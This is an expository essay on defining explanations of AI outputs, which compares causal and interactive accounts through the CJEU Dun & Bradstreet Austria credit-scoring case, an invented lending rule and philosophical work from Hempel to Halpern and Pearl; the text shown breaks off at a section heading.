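# What counts as an explanation of an AI system's output: causal and interactive definitions compared

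## The question, the terms and a worked case

An explanation of an AI system's output is, roughly, an answer to the question of why the system produced it, such as why a credit model refused an applicant or why a classifier marked a scan as abnormal. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to give such answers. Its researchers have many techniques but do not agree on what an answer must contain or achieve to count as an explanation. As a result, a system's developers, the people whose cases it decides and a court can read the same text and disagree about whether it explains the output.

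In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, but argued that trade secrecy spared it from saying more. Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the score had been produced. Vienna's city authority, which had to enforce that ruling, then found that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had disclosed nothing more. A Vienna court later appointed an expert, who said the agency had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received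 on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gave CK a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might suffice. The explanation must therefore be true to what the system did, and CK must be able to follow it. Accuracy was a real concern in this case because the Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency had told her something false. The score she received indicated very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated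 her the opposite.

Differing needs may partly explain why people judge such texts differently. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the lack of consensus to separate communities that have different concerns and mean different things when they ask an AI system "why?". Later work confirms that concerns differ. Developers use explanations to debug and refine models, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), whereas managers use them to justify outputs to customers. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) contrasts an organisation that wants to know whether a system will cut its costs with a person who wants to know whether it discriminates. But differing needs cannot fully explain the disagreement, because two people may want different explanations of a refusal and still agree on what an explanation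 is. In CK's case, the federal court and the city authority assessed the same text, written for one recipient, and reached opposite conclusions.

### The basic terms

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever someone offers to explain it the *explanans*. The *explainer* gives the explanation and the *listener* (many papers write "explainee") receives it. In CK's case the explanandum was her score, the explanans was the remark about equal weighting, the explainer was the agency and the listener was CK. The explainer need not be the system that produced the output. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the example of a smart coffee machine, whose explainer would usually be a smart home app on the owner's phone.

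Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Every why-question presupposes the thing to be explained, called the explanandum. "Why did the model refuse her?", for example, presupposes that the model refused her. Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs, where beetles have six. The user then asks why it inferred eight legs, and it highlights the legs it counted. The picture and the program are the same, but the explanandum has changed from the label to the leg count, so the first answer does not answer the second question.

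The word "explanation" also names both a product and a process, and Miller distinguishes two processes. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them, which produces the explanation as a product. In the social process, the explainer and listener interact so that the listener has enough information to understand the causes. A refusal letter is a product, and the phone call in which a clerk answers the applicant's questions about it is a social process. Some disagreements over definitions end once the parties notice that one means the letter and the other means the call. They may still disagree about whether a letter that the applicant reads but cannot understand is already an explanation, and that dispute is substantive.

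### Justification, interpretability and transparency

A *justification* is a case for why an output is good or right, and need not describe how the system produced it. If a lender defends a model's refusal of a loan by pointing out that the applicant later defaulted on a loan elsewhere, that may show the refusal was sound, but it doesn't show how the model reached it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) distinguishes good reasons for a decision from the actual reasons for it, and warns that in XAI the two very often differ. It criticizes researchers for winning people over with images in which a model seems to attend to the same parts of an object as a human would. Such images can persuade people that a model is good whether or not they reflect how it works.

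Others draw the line between explanation and justification differently. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) finds that some authors treat justification as a synonym of explanation, some as a part of it, and some as separate from it. Legal writers may instead treat explanation as a part of justification, as *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) does, where a justification must also show why the decision is right and just. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that technical explanations of credit scores frequently give consumers nothing they can act on, and that the legal right to an explanation should therefore extend to a legal justification. That would widen the legal term to cover both, but the argument still depends on the distinction, because Górski's point is that an account of a system's internal logic leaves out the legal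 and social reasons a refused borrower needs.

*Interpretability* is harder to define. Miller uses it for the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and equates it with explainability. An observer can gain that understanding from an explanation, or from a model simple enough to read. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve "interpretable" for models whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to grasp. They contrast these with post-hoc methods, which people apply to a finished model they cannot read. The wider literature follows neither usage consistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, identifies three positions: that interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, that explainable models are always interpretable but not the reverse, and that the words are interchangeable. *Adoption of Explainable Natural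 Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers, ten of whom tied explainability to a model's output, regardless of its inner workings. It is most useful to treat interpretability as a feature of a model relative to an observer, and an explanation as something somebody offers about a particular output.

*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system. Sending CK the formula that the Vienna expert asked for would have made her score more transparent, but it would not have explained the score by the Court's standard.

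### Two families of definition

Under a *causal definition*, an explanation is information about what caused the thing being explained. "Your application was refused because your debt is high" explains the refusal if and only if the debt was one of its causes, whether or not the applicant is satisfied.

On an *interactive definition*, whether something is an explanation depends on the listener. One version, the *exchange definition*, defines an explanation as a communicative act or dialogue that answers a listener's question. The other, the *effect definition*, defines it as whatever produces the relevant understanding or ability in the listener.

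Many authors want an explanation to meet both causal and interactive conditions. Verma, Lingenfelder and Klakow (2020), in *Defining Explanation in an AI Context*, report a conflict between a philosophical view, on which a statement explains only if the recipient accepts it, and computer scientists' demand that explanations be complete and accurate. Their own definition requires assessments that are faithful to the model and a transfer of relevant knowledge to the recipient. Zhong similarly observes that a claim about a model may need causal evidence, while its wording must suit the person who hears it. Combining the conditions is reasonable advice for someone building a system, but it does not settle whether a true account that the listener cannot follow, or a false one that satisfies the listener, counts as an explanation.

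Surveys confirm that usage is unsettled. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. These percentages are approximate, because the team used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of 25. The count may also have missed papers that gave a clear definition in ordinary words. But the team's separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners supports the same conclusion. Respondents named 40 different methods. Even within the most popular class, feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, 24 mentions were spread over 16 methods.

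*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) counted keywords in the definitions found across 100 articles reporting user studies. In definitions of "explanation", "understand" and "user" appeared seven times each, "reason" six times, "justification" three times and "causality" twice. These counts suggest an emphasis on the person receiving the explanation, but that would be expected in articles selected because they studied users. The counts also don't show whether "reason" meant a cause or an argument.

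Definitions of explainable AI vary as much. A review of its use in education, *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), collected 15. Some define it as a set of techniques, one as a type of AI, and one as a movement. Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, found no universally accepted definition of explanation. For their interviews, they defined it broadly as any feature of a system that makes it more interpretable and transparent, and so clearer to users. This definition combines three of the terms above.

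Even definitions from the same family can classify the same case differently. The four that Leue and colleagues compare all refer to the audience's understanding. One requires that the information make any representative member of a target group understand the explanandum in some respect, while another requires only that it contribute to the recipient's understanding. A hint that helps a little, but not enough to produce understanding, counts as an explanation only under the second definition.

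### The lending case

A small invented case illustrates these differences. A lender's model refuses applicants who meet any one of three conditions: low income, high debt, or a postcode on a list. It approves everyone else. Two people apply.

| Condition in the rule | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income is low | Yes | No |
| Debt is high | Yes | No |
| Postcode is on the list | No | Yes |
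| **Model's output** | **Refuse** | **Refuse** |

Real scoring models are rarely this simple. This one is simple so that readers can see the whole rule, and any disagreement about what counts as an explanation can't be due to ignorance of how the model works.

The postcode condition has real counterparts. The Vienna expert listed CK's address among the data that might have been used in her score, and Górski notes that seemingly neutral data can act as a proxy for race or gender. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A lender might therefore be unable to justify Applicant 2's refusal even with a complete explanation of it.

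A definition of explanation can now serve as a test. It takes four inputs, namely a system, an output, a question and a listener, and for any candidate explanation it returns a verdict: this is an explanation, or it is not. For Applicant 1 the system is the rule, the output is the refusal, the question is "Why did the model refuse me?" and the listener is the applicant. The candidates might include these:

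- "Your income is low."
- "Your income is low and your debt is high."
- The full rule, printed without comment.
- "You did not meet our lending criteria."

Replacing the applicant with an auditor changes only one input, as does replacing the question with "What would I have to change to get the loan?" Not every definition uses every input. Under a strictly causal definition, if the applicant and the auditor ask the same question, the same sentence counts as an explanation for both or for neither. Under an effect definition, it may count for only one of them, and in the purest form of that definition this can happen without any reference to the lender's rule.

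## Explanation as finding causes and choosing among them

In the mid-twentieth century, the leading view among philosophers of science was that to explain an event is to show that it had to happen, given the laws of nature and the circumstances. Causes became central to the definition of explanation largely because too many things count as explanations under that view.

### Why derivation is not enough

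*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gave the view its standard form. Its opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the expanding tube leaves more room inside. The mercury then rises because, once warm, it expands more than glass. Some statements in the explanation describe particular conditions, such as that the tube is glass and is now in hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they logically entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

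Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The explanandum (the description of what is being explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it). The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs, and it must be testable by experiment or observation. It must also be true, not just strongly supported by evidence, because otherwise an account could be a correct explanation and then stop being one when new evidence arrived. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at speed" is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

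The lender's rule fits this pattern if we treat it as a law. The model refuses anyone with a low income, and Applicant 1 has a low income, so the model refuses Applicant 1.

But a derivation can often work in both directions. In an example from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, a 15-metre flagpole casts a shadow. If the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, we can derive that the shadow is 20 metres long. We can also derive the pole's height from the sun's angle and the shadow's length. Both derivations use the same law and true premises, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is 15 metres tall. The natural remedy is to require that an explanation cite causes. The pole causes the shadow by blocking the light, while the shadow has no effect on the pole.

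In the lending case, likewise, anyone who knows the rule and knows that the model refused Applicant 2 despite a good income and little debt can deduce that Applicant 2's postcode is on the list. The refusal is evidence that the postcode is on the list, but it does not explain why the postcode is there.

The explanation of an algorithm's output depends on the order of causes inside the computation, which may be the reverse of their order in the world. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman points out that if a program calculates a pole's height from the length of its shadow, the shadow helps to explain the program's output, even though in the world the pole causes the shadow. Likewise, a postcode can cause a program to refuse a loan even if it has no influence on whether people repay.

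### Causal histories and what-if questions

David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* offers the simplest causal definition, that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". In Lewis's example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car together cause a crash. Each of these has its own causes, going back to the driver's childhood and the building of the road. Any information about this history counts as explanatory, including information about what was not part of it. Someone who says that a CIA agent was present by pure coincidence when a statesman dropped dead explains the agent's presence by ruling out a plot. Even the proverbially empty claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" rules out some possibilities, such as that opium is inert and the merchants secretly give each buyer a real sedative.

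By this standard, "You did not meet our lending criteria" carries some explanatory information, since it rules out a lost file or a clerk's whim. Lewis would call it a poor explanation, or perhaps no explanation, and sees no need to decide which. Lewis lists several ways an explanation can be bad. Its information may be false, too slight, already familiar to the recipient, about the wrong part of the history, or too jumbled to take in. Lewis also considers the proposal that a good explanation must produce understanding, which is central to the effect definition. Lewis replies that if understanding an event just means having information about its causes, the requirement is empty, because any explanation the recipient takes in will meet it.

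James Woodward's definition, from 2003, is more demanding. Woodward ties causes to control: as Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, summarises the idea, X is a cause of Y if someone could alter Y, or at least how probable its values are, by manipulating X. The manipulation must be an *intervention*, which sets X to a chosen value from outside and does not affect Y by any other route. Suppose that a variable Y has the value y and someone asks why. An explanation then consists of a generalisation G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. It must meet three conditions:

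- G and the statement about X are true, or approximately true.
- According to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
- Some intervention would change X to another value, and G correctly describes the different value that Y would then take.

The last condition requires an explanation to answer at least one question of the form "what if things had been different?" To answer it, someone considers a *counterfactual*, a case that did not occur, by changing a possible cause and working out the result.

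For Applicant 2, a suitable explanation is that the model refuses people with sound finances if their postcode is on the list and approves them otherwise, and that this applicant's postcode is listed. An intervention that gave Applicant 2 an unlisted postcode would turn the refusal into an approval, as the generalisation predicts. "Your income is low" is a worse explanation for Applicant 1, because raising the income would change nothing while the debt was still high. To satisfy Woodward, an answer has to treat income and debt as a pair. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements do not draw this distinction, since the refusal follows from the rule and the low income alone. On Lewis's definition, whether low income explains the refusal depends on whether it is a cause when high debt would have produced the refusal anyway. Lewis leaves that question to a theory of causation, such as the one that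 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl state in structural equations.

McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, describes an AI system that rejects a loan candidate. The explanation offered is that the candidate's employment contract is too short, but the system, which learned from biased historical data, would have rejected the candidate anyway on the basis of ethnicity. McDonnell grants that the statement about the contract seems to qualify as an explanation, but it is misleading because it implies that a longer contract would change the verdict, and it hides the discrimination. Stating which interventions would change the outcome reveals the discrimination, because no change to the contract would be enough.

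### Buijsman's definition and explanatory depth

Buijsman adapts Woodward's definition to algorithms. Let b be the algorithm, X₁ the input it received and b(X₁) its output. An explanation of the output is a generalisation G that reproduces it within a chosen margin of error δ, so that G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± δ. G must also reproduce, within the same margin, the algorithm's different output for at least one other input X₂.

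Many products of XAI fail this test. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output, but it doesn't show how they affected it. Buijsman regards such maps as useful for catching errors, such as a supposed tank detector relying on the sky, but not as explanations. LORE, another example, gives one rule for the actual output and separate rules for other outputs. It might report that a lender's model refuses clerks under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and that it would have granted the loan at an income above 900. No single rule covers both cases, so a clerk earning 850 can't tell what the model would decide.

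A counterfactual alone does not meet this definition either. If a baseball breaks a window, "it would not have broken had the ball been slower" seems explanatory because, Buijsman argues, listeners supply the missing rule that glass breaks above a certain speed. "It would not have broken had the Earth been heavier" may be just as true, since stronger gravity would have brought the ball down before it reached the window, but it does not help anyone who cannot see the rule behind it. The definition is therefore stricter than the view of the Court of Justice, which suggested that a counterfactual might be enough for CK. On Buijsman's view, a counterfactual would explain her score only if it led her to a correct rule, and credit models can be so irregular that she guesses the wrong one.

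The evidence Buijsman cites supports this only in part. In one experiment, participants saw a system's advice on insulin doses. Those who also saw two contrasting cases were no better at identifying the decisive factor, or at predicting the system's advice, than those who saw no explanation. Participants who saw a rule identified the factor more often but were no better at predicting the advice.

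In its basic form the definition is also lenient in one respect. Take the generalisation "The model refuses people with low incomes and approves everyone else". It gets Applicant 1's refusal right, and it gets right the approval of a person who meets none of the lender's three conditions, so it qualifies. Yet it wrongly implies that Applicant 1 needed only a higher income. Buijsman can treat this as a lack of *explanatory depth*, which grows with the number of what-if questions that a generalisation answers correctly. Depth has several sources:

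- **Accuracy.** The generalisation makes fewer errors about the algorithm's outputs.
- **Breadth.** It covers more cases, and perhaps more than one algorithm. Some image classifiers recognise the tench, a fish popular with anglers, by the fingers of the person holding it. "Classifiers pick up irrelevant features that go with a label in the training data" explains this, and it also explains why a hiring system rejects women who apply for engineering jobs.
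- **Abstraction.** It describes the cause at a suitable level.

McDonnell illustrates the last point with a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at all and only red patches. She pecks at a scarlet patch. "Because it was scarlet" wrongly implies that she would not have pecked at a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" wrongly implies that she would have pecked at a blue one. "Because it was red" avoids both errors. A lender faces the same choice between citing an applicant's exact income, a low income, and unsuitable finances.

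Yao draws a different lesson from Woodward. If causes are things one can intervene on, people who want to change different things need different explanations. Someone who asks why a classifier labels an image as it does may want to know which features of the image mattered, or how labels were distributed in the training data. Changing the features alters the output for similar images, while changing the training data alters the classifier. Yao therefore distinguishes four types of explanation. Three describe causes, and the fourth stretches the word "explanation" to cover justifying the use of a model in its social setting.

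### How people infer causes

Whoever wrote the lender's rule knows what caused each refusal. Most explainers don't know the cause and must infer it from the effect. This kind of inference is called *abduction*. Miller, following Josephson and Josephson, describes it as concluding that a hypothesis is probably true because it would explain a collection of data better than any other hypothesis does. For example, an applicant who notices that the lender has refused everyone on one street, rich and poor, might infer that the model uses postcodes.

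Miller argues that a system explaining its own decisions does not need abduction, because it is certain of their causes. This is true of a program with an explicit rule, but people who explain a neural network from outside, including its developers, usually have to propose hypotheses and test them.

Josephson and Josephson define an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility", and they use a bag of red balls to distinguish this from a statistical generalisation. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a bad answer to why a particular ball is red, since it mentions nothing that made the ball red, such as someone painting it. It does answer why a red ball came out of the bag, because the contents of the bag caused that event. Miller adds the example of a student who asks why they scored only 50% on an exam and would not be satisfied to hear that most students scored about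 50%. For the same reason, a lender who tells Applicant 1 that the model refuses most people on that street has not yet said what caused this refusal.

People do not always judge the most probable hypothesis to be the best. Miller describes experiments in which Tania Lombrozo gave participants a patient's symptoms, which could be explained by either a single disease or several separate ones. When participants were not told how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. When Lombrozo gave them figures that made the separate diseases the more likely explanation, their preference for one disease weakened but persisted. It weakened further when she stated the joint probability outright. Someone left to infer why a model produced an output may therefore settle on one cause when there were two.

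Social psychologists study a related process, *attribution*, by which people identify the causes of behaviour. Fritz Heider, who founded this research, thought people look for explanations to build a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. He distinguished internal causes, in the person, from external causes, in the situation. Harold Kelley later proposed that people find causes by observing what varies along with the effect. His proposal failed as a full account, partly because people can identify a cause from a single case.

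Kelley's distinction between multiple sufficient causes and multiple necessary causes has lasted better. Sufficient causes can each produce the effect alone, as low income and high debt could for Applicant 1. Necessary causes produce it only together, as low income and high debt would if the lender refused only people with both. According to the psychologist Denis Hilton, when several causes could each be sufficient, evidence for one makes people doubt the others, which he calls discounting. When all the causes are necessary, people still believe in each but leave some unmentioned, which he calls backgrounding. Discounting usually makes sense when only one of the possible causes is likely to be real. It would mislead Applicant 1, who might hear about the high debt and conclude that income was not an obstacle.

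### Reasons and causes

Attribution research also raises the question of whether machines have reasons. Bertram Malle, whose framework Miller considers the most complete, argues that people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes and intentional behaviour mainly by *reasons*, the beliefs and desires someone acted on. For example, "He fell because the floor was wet" gives a cause, while "She chose that book because she wanted to learn Greek" gives a reason. People also explain intentional acts by factors behind the reasons, such as personality or culture, and by factors that enabled the act to succeed, such as skill.

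Miller expects people to want explanations of AI systems in these same terms. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. The experiment is good evidence about how people see behaviour, but it does not support the idea that such descriptions are true, because the shapes had no intentions.

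Whether reasons apply to an AI system depends on how the system works. Some planning programs explicitly represent goals and the state of the world, and use these representations to choose actions. If such a program sends a robot to a charging station because it has the goal of staying powered, that goal is something like a reason for the action, and also a cause of it. Broekens and colleagues, whose work Miller reviews, built explanations for agents of this kind. They found that people preferred to hear the goal when a single action would achieve it, and also valued hearing the next intended step when the action was part of a longer sequence. Miller suggests that other facts about a planner, such as that it always minimises cost, are more like personality traits, which help explain a person's reasons.

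The lender's rule has no goals or beliefs, so "the model wanted to avoid a default" is false if taken literally, though the lender may have had that aim. Daniel Dennett notes that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, but ball bearings are round because designers had a use for round ones. Asking what the postcode condition is for makes sense if someone at the lender wrote it. If a model learned the condition from old data, the only question with an answer may be how it came about.

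### Fact and foil

However people find causes, they find more than they can use in an explanation. Miller cites a diagram of the causes of a fatal accident in a story a few paragraphs long. The diagram has more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people explaining an event name only one or two. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, observes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire but that normally only the spark explains it. John Stuart Mill regarded such choices as essentially arbitrary. Germund Hesslow objected that they can't be, since different people tend to make the same ones.

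People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. In the question "Why P rather than Q?", Lipton calls P the *fact* and Q, the outcome that did not occur, the *foil*. A foil is an alternative outcome, often one the person asking expected, whereas a counterfactual in Woodward's definition describes what the outcome would be if a possible cause were changed.

Under Lipton's Difference Condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing something that caused P and has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller's later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), quotes a similar idea from Lewis, that the answer should cite only the features that distinguish the actual causal history from its alternative.

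Miller's imaginary arthropod classifier shows how much this removes. It uses five features: the number of legs, eyes and wings, and whether the animal has a stinger and compound eyes. Suppose it finds six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, two wings and no stinger in a picture, and labels the animal a fly.

| Question | Features that answer it | Features that both have |
|---|---|---|
| Why a fly rather than a beetle? | Five eyes, where beetles have two | Legs, wings, compound eyes, no stinger |
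| Why a fly rather than a bee? | Two wings, where bees have four, and no stinger | Legs, number of eyes, compound eyes |
| Why a fly rather than a spider? | Six legs, five compound eyes and two wings, where spiders have eight legs, eight simple eyes and no wings | No stinger |

The program, the picture and the label are the same in each row. The answer "it has six legs" is useful to someone who expected a spider, but not to someone who expected a beetle, which also has six legs. A complete explanation of the label would have to mention all five features.

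A foil is easy to miss when nobody states it. Miller asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is a bad answer if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. People can often infer the foil from tone and context, but software has difficulty with this. Buijsman complains that LIME and SHAP, two popular feature-attribution tools, do not let a user name a foil and often in effect compare an output with the model's average output. A refused applicant, for example, wants the refusal compared with an approval instead.

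The lending model has only two outputs, but a refusal still has several possible foils. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller reports, distinguish contrasts between properties, between objects and between times. An applicant might ask why the model refused the loan rather than approving it, why it refused this application and approved a neighbour's, or why it refused today after approving last year. The contrast with approval removes background causes of the refusal, such as submitting an application, which approved applicants did too.

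Contrastive questions do not settle every dispute about Applicant 1. If low income was a cause of the refusal, then "Your income is low" satisfies Lipton's condition, because low income would be absent from the history of an approval. McDonnell treats the contrastive question more strictly. In the short-contract case, the contract cannot fully explain why the system rejected the candidate rather than accepting them, since a longer contract would not have led to an acceptance. By that reasoning, Applicant 1 must hear about both income and debt. The stricter reading is better for anyone who plans to act on the answer.

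Philosophers also disagree about whether every explanation has a foil. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, calls those who think so contrastivists. Miller largely sides with them. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically because they are curious about how it fits into the world, and that the answer must then give an unbroken causal chain.

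In an experiment that Miller describes, Chin-Parker and Cantelon tested the role of contrast by asking some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. Participants who gave descriptions mentioned significantly more features, while those who gave explanations concentrated on the features that set the category apart from others. This supports the idea that people select features by contrast when they explain a classification. Many AI systems classify things, so the result is relevant to explaining their outputs, but it can't show that people answer every why-question this way.

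### The preference for abnormal causes

Comparing an event with a foil may leave several differences, and people then tend to favour whatever was abnormal. Hilton and Ben Slugoski, who proposed this account, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Faulty seals explain the explosion better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, even though both were necessary, because oxygen is present at every launch.

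Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already found a similar pattern in experiments that Miller recounts. Participants read about a Mr Jones, who died on the way home when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other he took his normal route but left early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They were more likely to imagine a different route if they had read about the unusual one, and a different departure time if they had read that he left early. When asked to empathise with the truck driver's family instead, participants more often imagined the driver acting differently. The task measures which causes people imagine away, and these may not be the causes they would offer as an explanation.

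People also treat breaking a rule as abnormal. Samland and Waldmann described a university department where administrative assistants may take pens from a cupboard but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and none are left. Participants rated the professor's action as a cause of the shortage more than three times as strongly as the assistant's, although both contributed equally. The gap nearly vanished in a version with a good outcome, where a doctor with permission and an intern without it both approved a drug, and the resulting double dose cured the patient. Hilton's interpretation is that people in such studies take "cause" to mean "morally or institutionally responsible".

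Intention has a similar effect. Hilton and colleagues told participants about a road accident caused by ice. Depending on the version, the water that froze came from a storm, from someone who spilled it by accident, or from someone who sprayed the road on purpose. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

These experiments used stories about people, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would explain an AI system's output. They suggest that if an applicant had both high debt and a listed postcode, many people would name the postcode as the cause, because they think a lender should not use it. The two conditions have the same role in the rule, so the choice between them reflects a norm that the listener brings. This makes it hard to determine from a purely causal definition which cause is the right one to mention.

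Cheng and Novick (1991) proposed an alternative to abnormality as the principle for choosing among causes. They note that accident investigators do not blame gravity for a plane crash, but treat it as a condition that enabled the crash. They proposed a model to explain this distinction and ran two experiments to test it against theories based on normality and on the rules of conversation.

### Whether a display of causes is an explanation

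Miller concludes from this research that extracting a causal chain and showing it to a person is causal attribution, not necessarily an explanation. The person might use the chain to construct an explanation, but whoever displayed it has not given one. Miller thinks that much work in XAI stops there, after what is often the easiest part of the task. Part of the argument is practical, because lay users cannot be expected to interpret the causal chain of most AI models. The rest follows from Miller's view that explaining includes selecting among the causes, which displaying the chain does not do.

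One reply is that the listener can select the relevant causes, and in the lending case this works. If the lender prints the full rule, Applicant 1 can read its three conditions, recognise two of them and ignore the postcode. The applicant also knows the foil, which the lender might have to guess. Lewis's definition supports this reply because the printed rule contains information about how the refusal came about. Lewis does say that an explainer can give people more information than they can handle, or present it in a disorganised way, but lists this as a way of explaining badly.

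The reply has further support, because whoever selects the causes also decides what the listener will not see. In McDonnell's example, the explainer who selected the short contract concealed the role of ethnicity, which a full display would have revealed. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore has good reason to prefer the full display.

The reply is less convincing for larger displays. A person cannot pick out the relevant causes from the millions of numerical operations in a neural network, even if all of them are on the screen. In that case, Miller's claim is convincing as a claim about what it takes to *give* someone an explanation. But the printed rule and the neural network differ only in size and in how well the reader can understand them. If the same kind of display explains an output to an expert but not to a novice, then whether it is an explanation depends on the reader,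 and the definition is no longer strictly causal. To keep it strictly causal, one has to say with Lewis that the display contains explanatory information in both cases, but that the novice has received it in a form they cannot use.

### Explanations that cite no cause

Some things that people call explanations do not seem to concern causes. Miller mentions explaining what happened and explaining what someone meant by a remark, but sets both aside as raising different problems for AI. Philosophers have also developed accounts of non-causal explanation in science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) leaves to a separate entry.

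Lewis denies that any particular event has a non-causal explanation, and discusses three apparent counterexamples. In one, a ray of light is said to pass through a certain point in a block of glass because that point lies on the quickest path to where the ray comes out. The light does not choose this path in advance. Lewis doubts that this explains anything, but adds that if it does, it is because a listener who already knows how glass bends light can infer something about the causes.

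Another example is a collapsing star that stops shrinking because the laws of physics allow no denser state. Nothing pushed back against the collapse. Lewis replies that this is still information about causes, because we learn that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. Miller's arthropod classifier is a similar case. A user points out that an octopus can also have eight legs, and asks why the program did not label the picture as an octopus. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods. No feature of the picture counted against "octopus", because the program had no such label.

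Lewis's last example is Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. The antibodies do not cause his immunity, since having them is what his immunity consists in. Lewis agrees that this explains something without citing causes, but he says it explains a general fact rather than an event. The general fact is that something protects Walt, and the antibodies are the particular thing that does. Applicant 1 could similarly ask, "Why do I meet any of the lender's conditions for refusal?" The answer "Because your income is low" identifies a condition the applicant meets rather than a cause of meeting one, so a definition limited to the causes of events does not cover it.

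## A formal causal definition and what it says about a classifier

Applicant 1's high debt would have led to a refusal even with a higher income, so Lewis's definition leaves open whether the low income explains the refusal. Halpern and Pearl settle such cases with a mathematical model of what depends on what. Their definition of explanation gives exact answers in the lending case, and computer scientists have used a later version of it to build software that explains the labels image classifiers produce.

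### Structural causal models

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, a two-part paper whose journal version appeared in 2005, represent a situation as a *structural causal model*. For the lending case, the model has these ingredients:

- **Variables.** Four variables take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: LowIncome, HighDebt, ListedPostcode and Refuse. They are *endogenous*, which means that the model determines their values. *Exogenous* variables stand for whatever lies outside the model, such as the events that led to a person's income, debts and address.
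- **Equations.** Each endogenous variable has an equation that works out its value from other variables. The lender's rule is one of them: Refuse = LowIncome or HighDebt or ListedPostcode.
- **A context.** A *context* gives every exogenous variable a value and so, in a model without feedback, settles all the others. In Applicant 1's context, LowIncome = 1, HighDebt = 1 and ListedPostcode = 0, which makes Refuse = 1.

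An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If we set LowIncome to 0 for Applicant 1, the lender's rule still yields Refuse = 1 because of the debt. The equals sign assigns a value to the variable on its left, as in a computer program, so if a manager overrides the model and sets Refuse to 0, the applicant's income does not rise. Hempel and Oppenheim's derivations had no such direction, which is why they could go from the length of the shadow to the height of the flagpole.

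A model like this already contains causal claims, so we cannot use it to define causation. Halpern and Pearl accept that. They aim to use general causal knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, to identify the cause of a particular fire. In the lending case, the general knowledge is the lender's program, which nobody disputes.

### What caused Applicant 1's refusal

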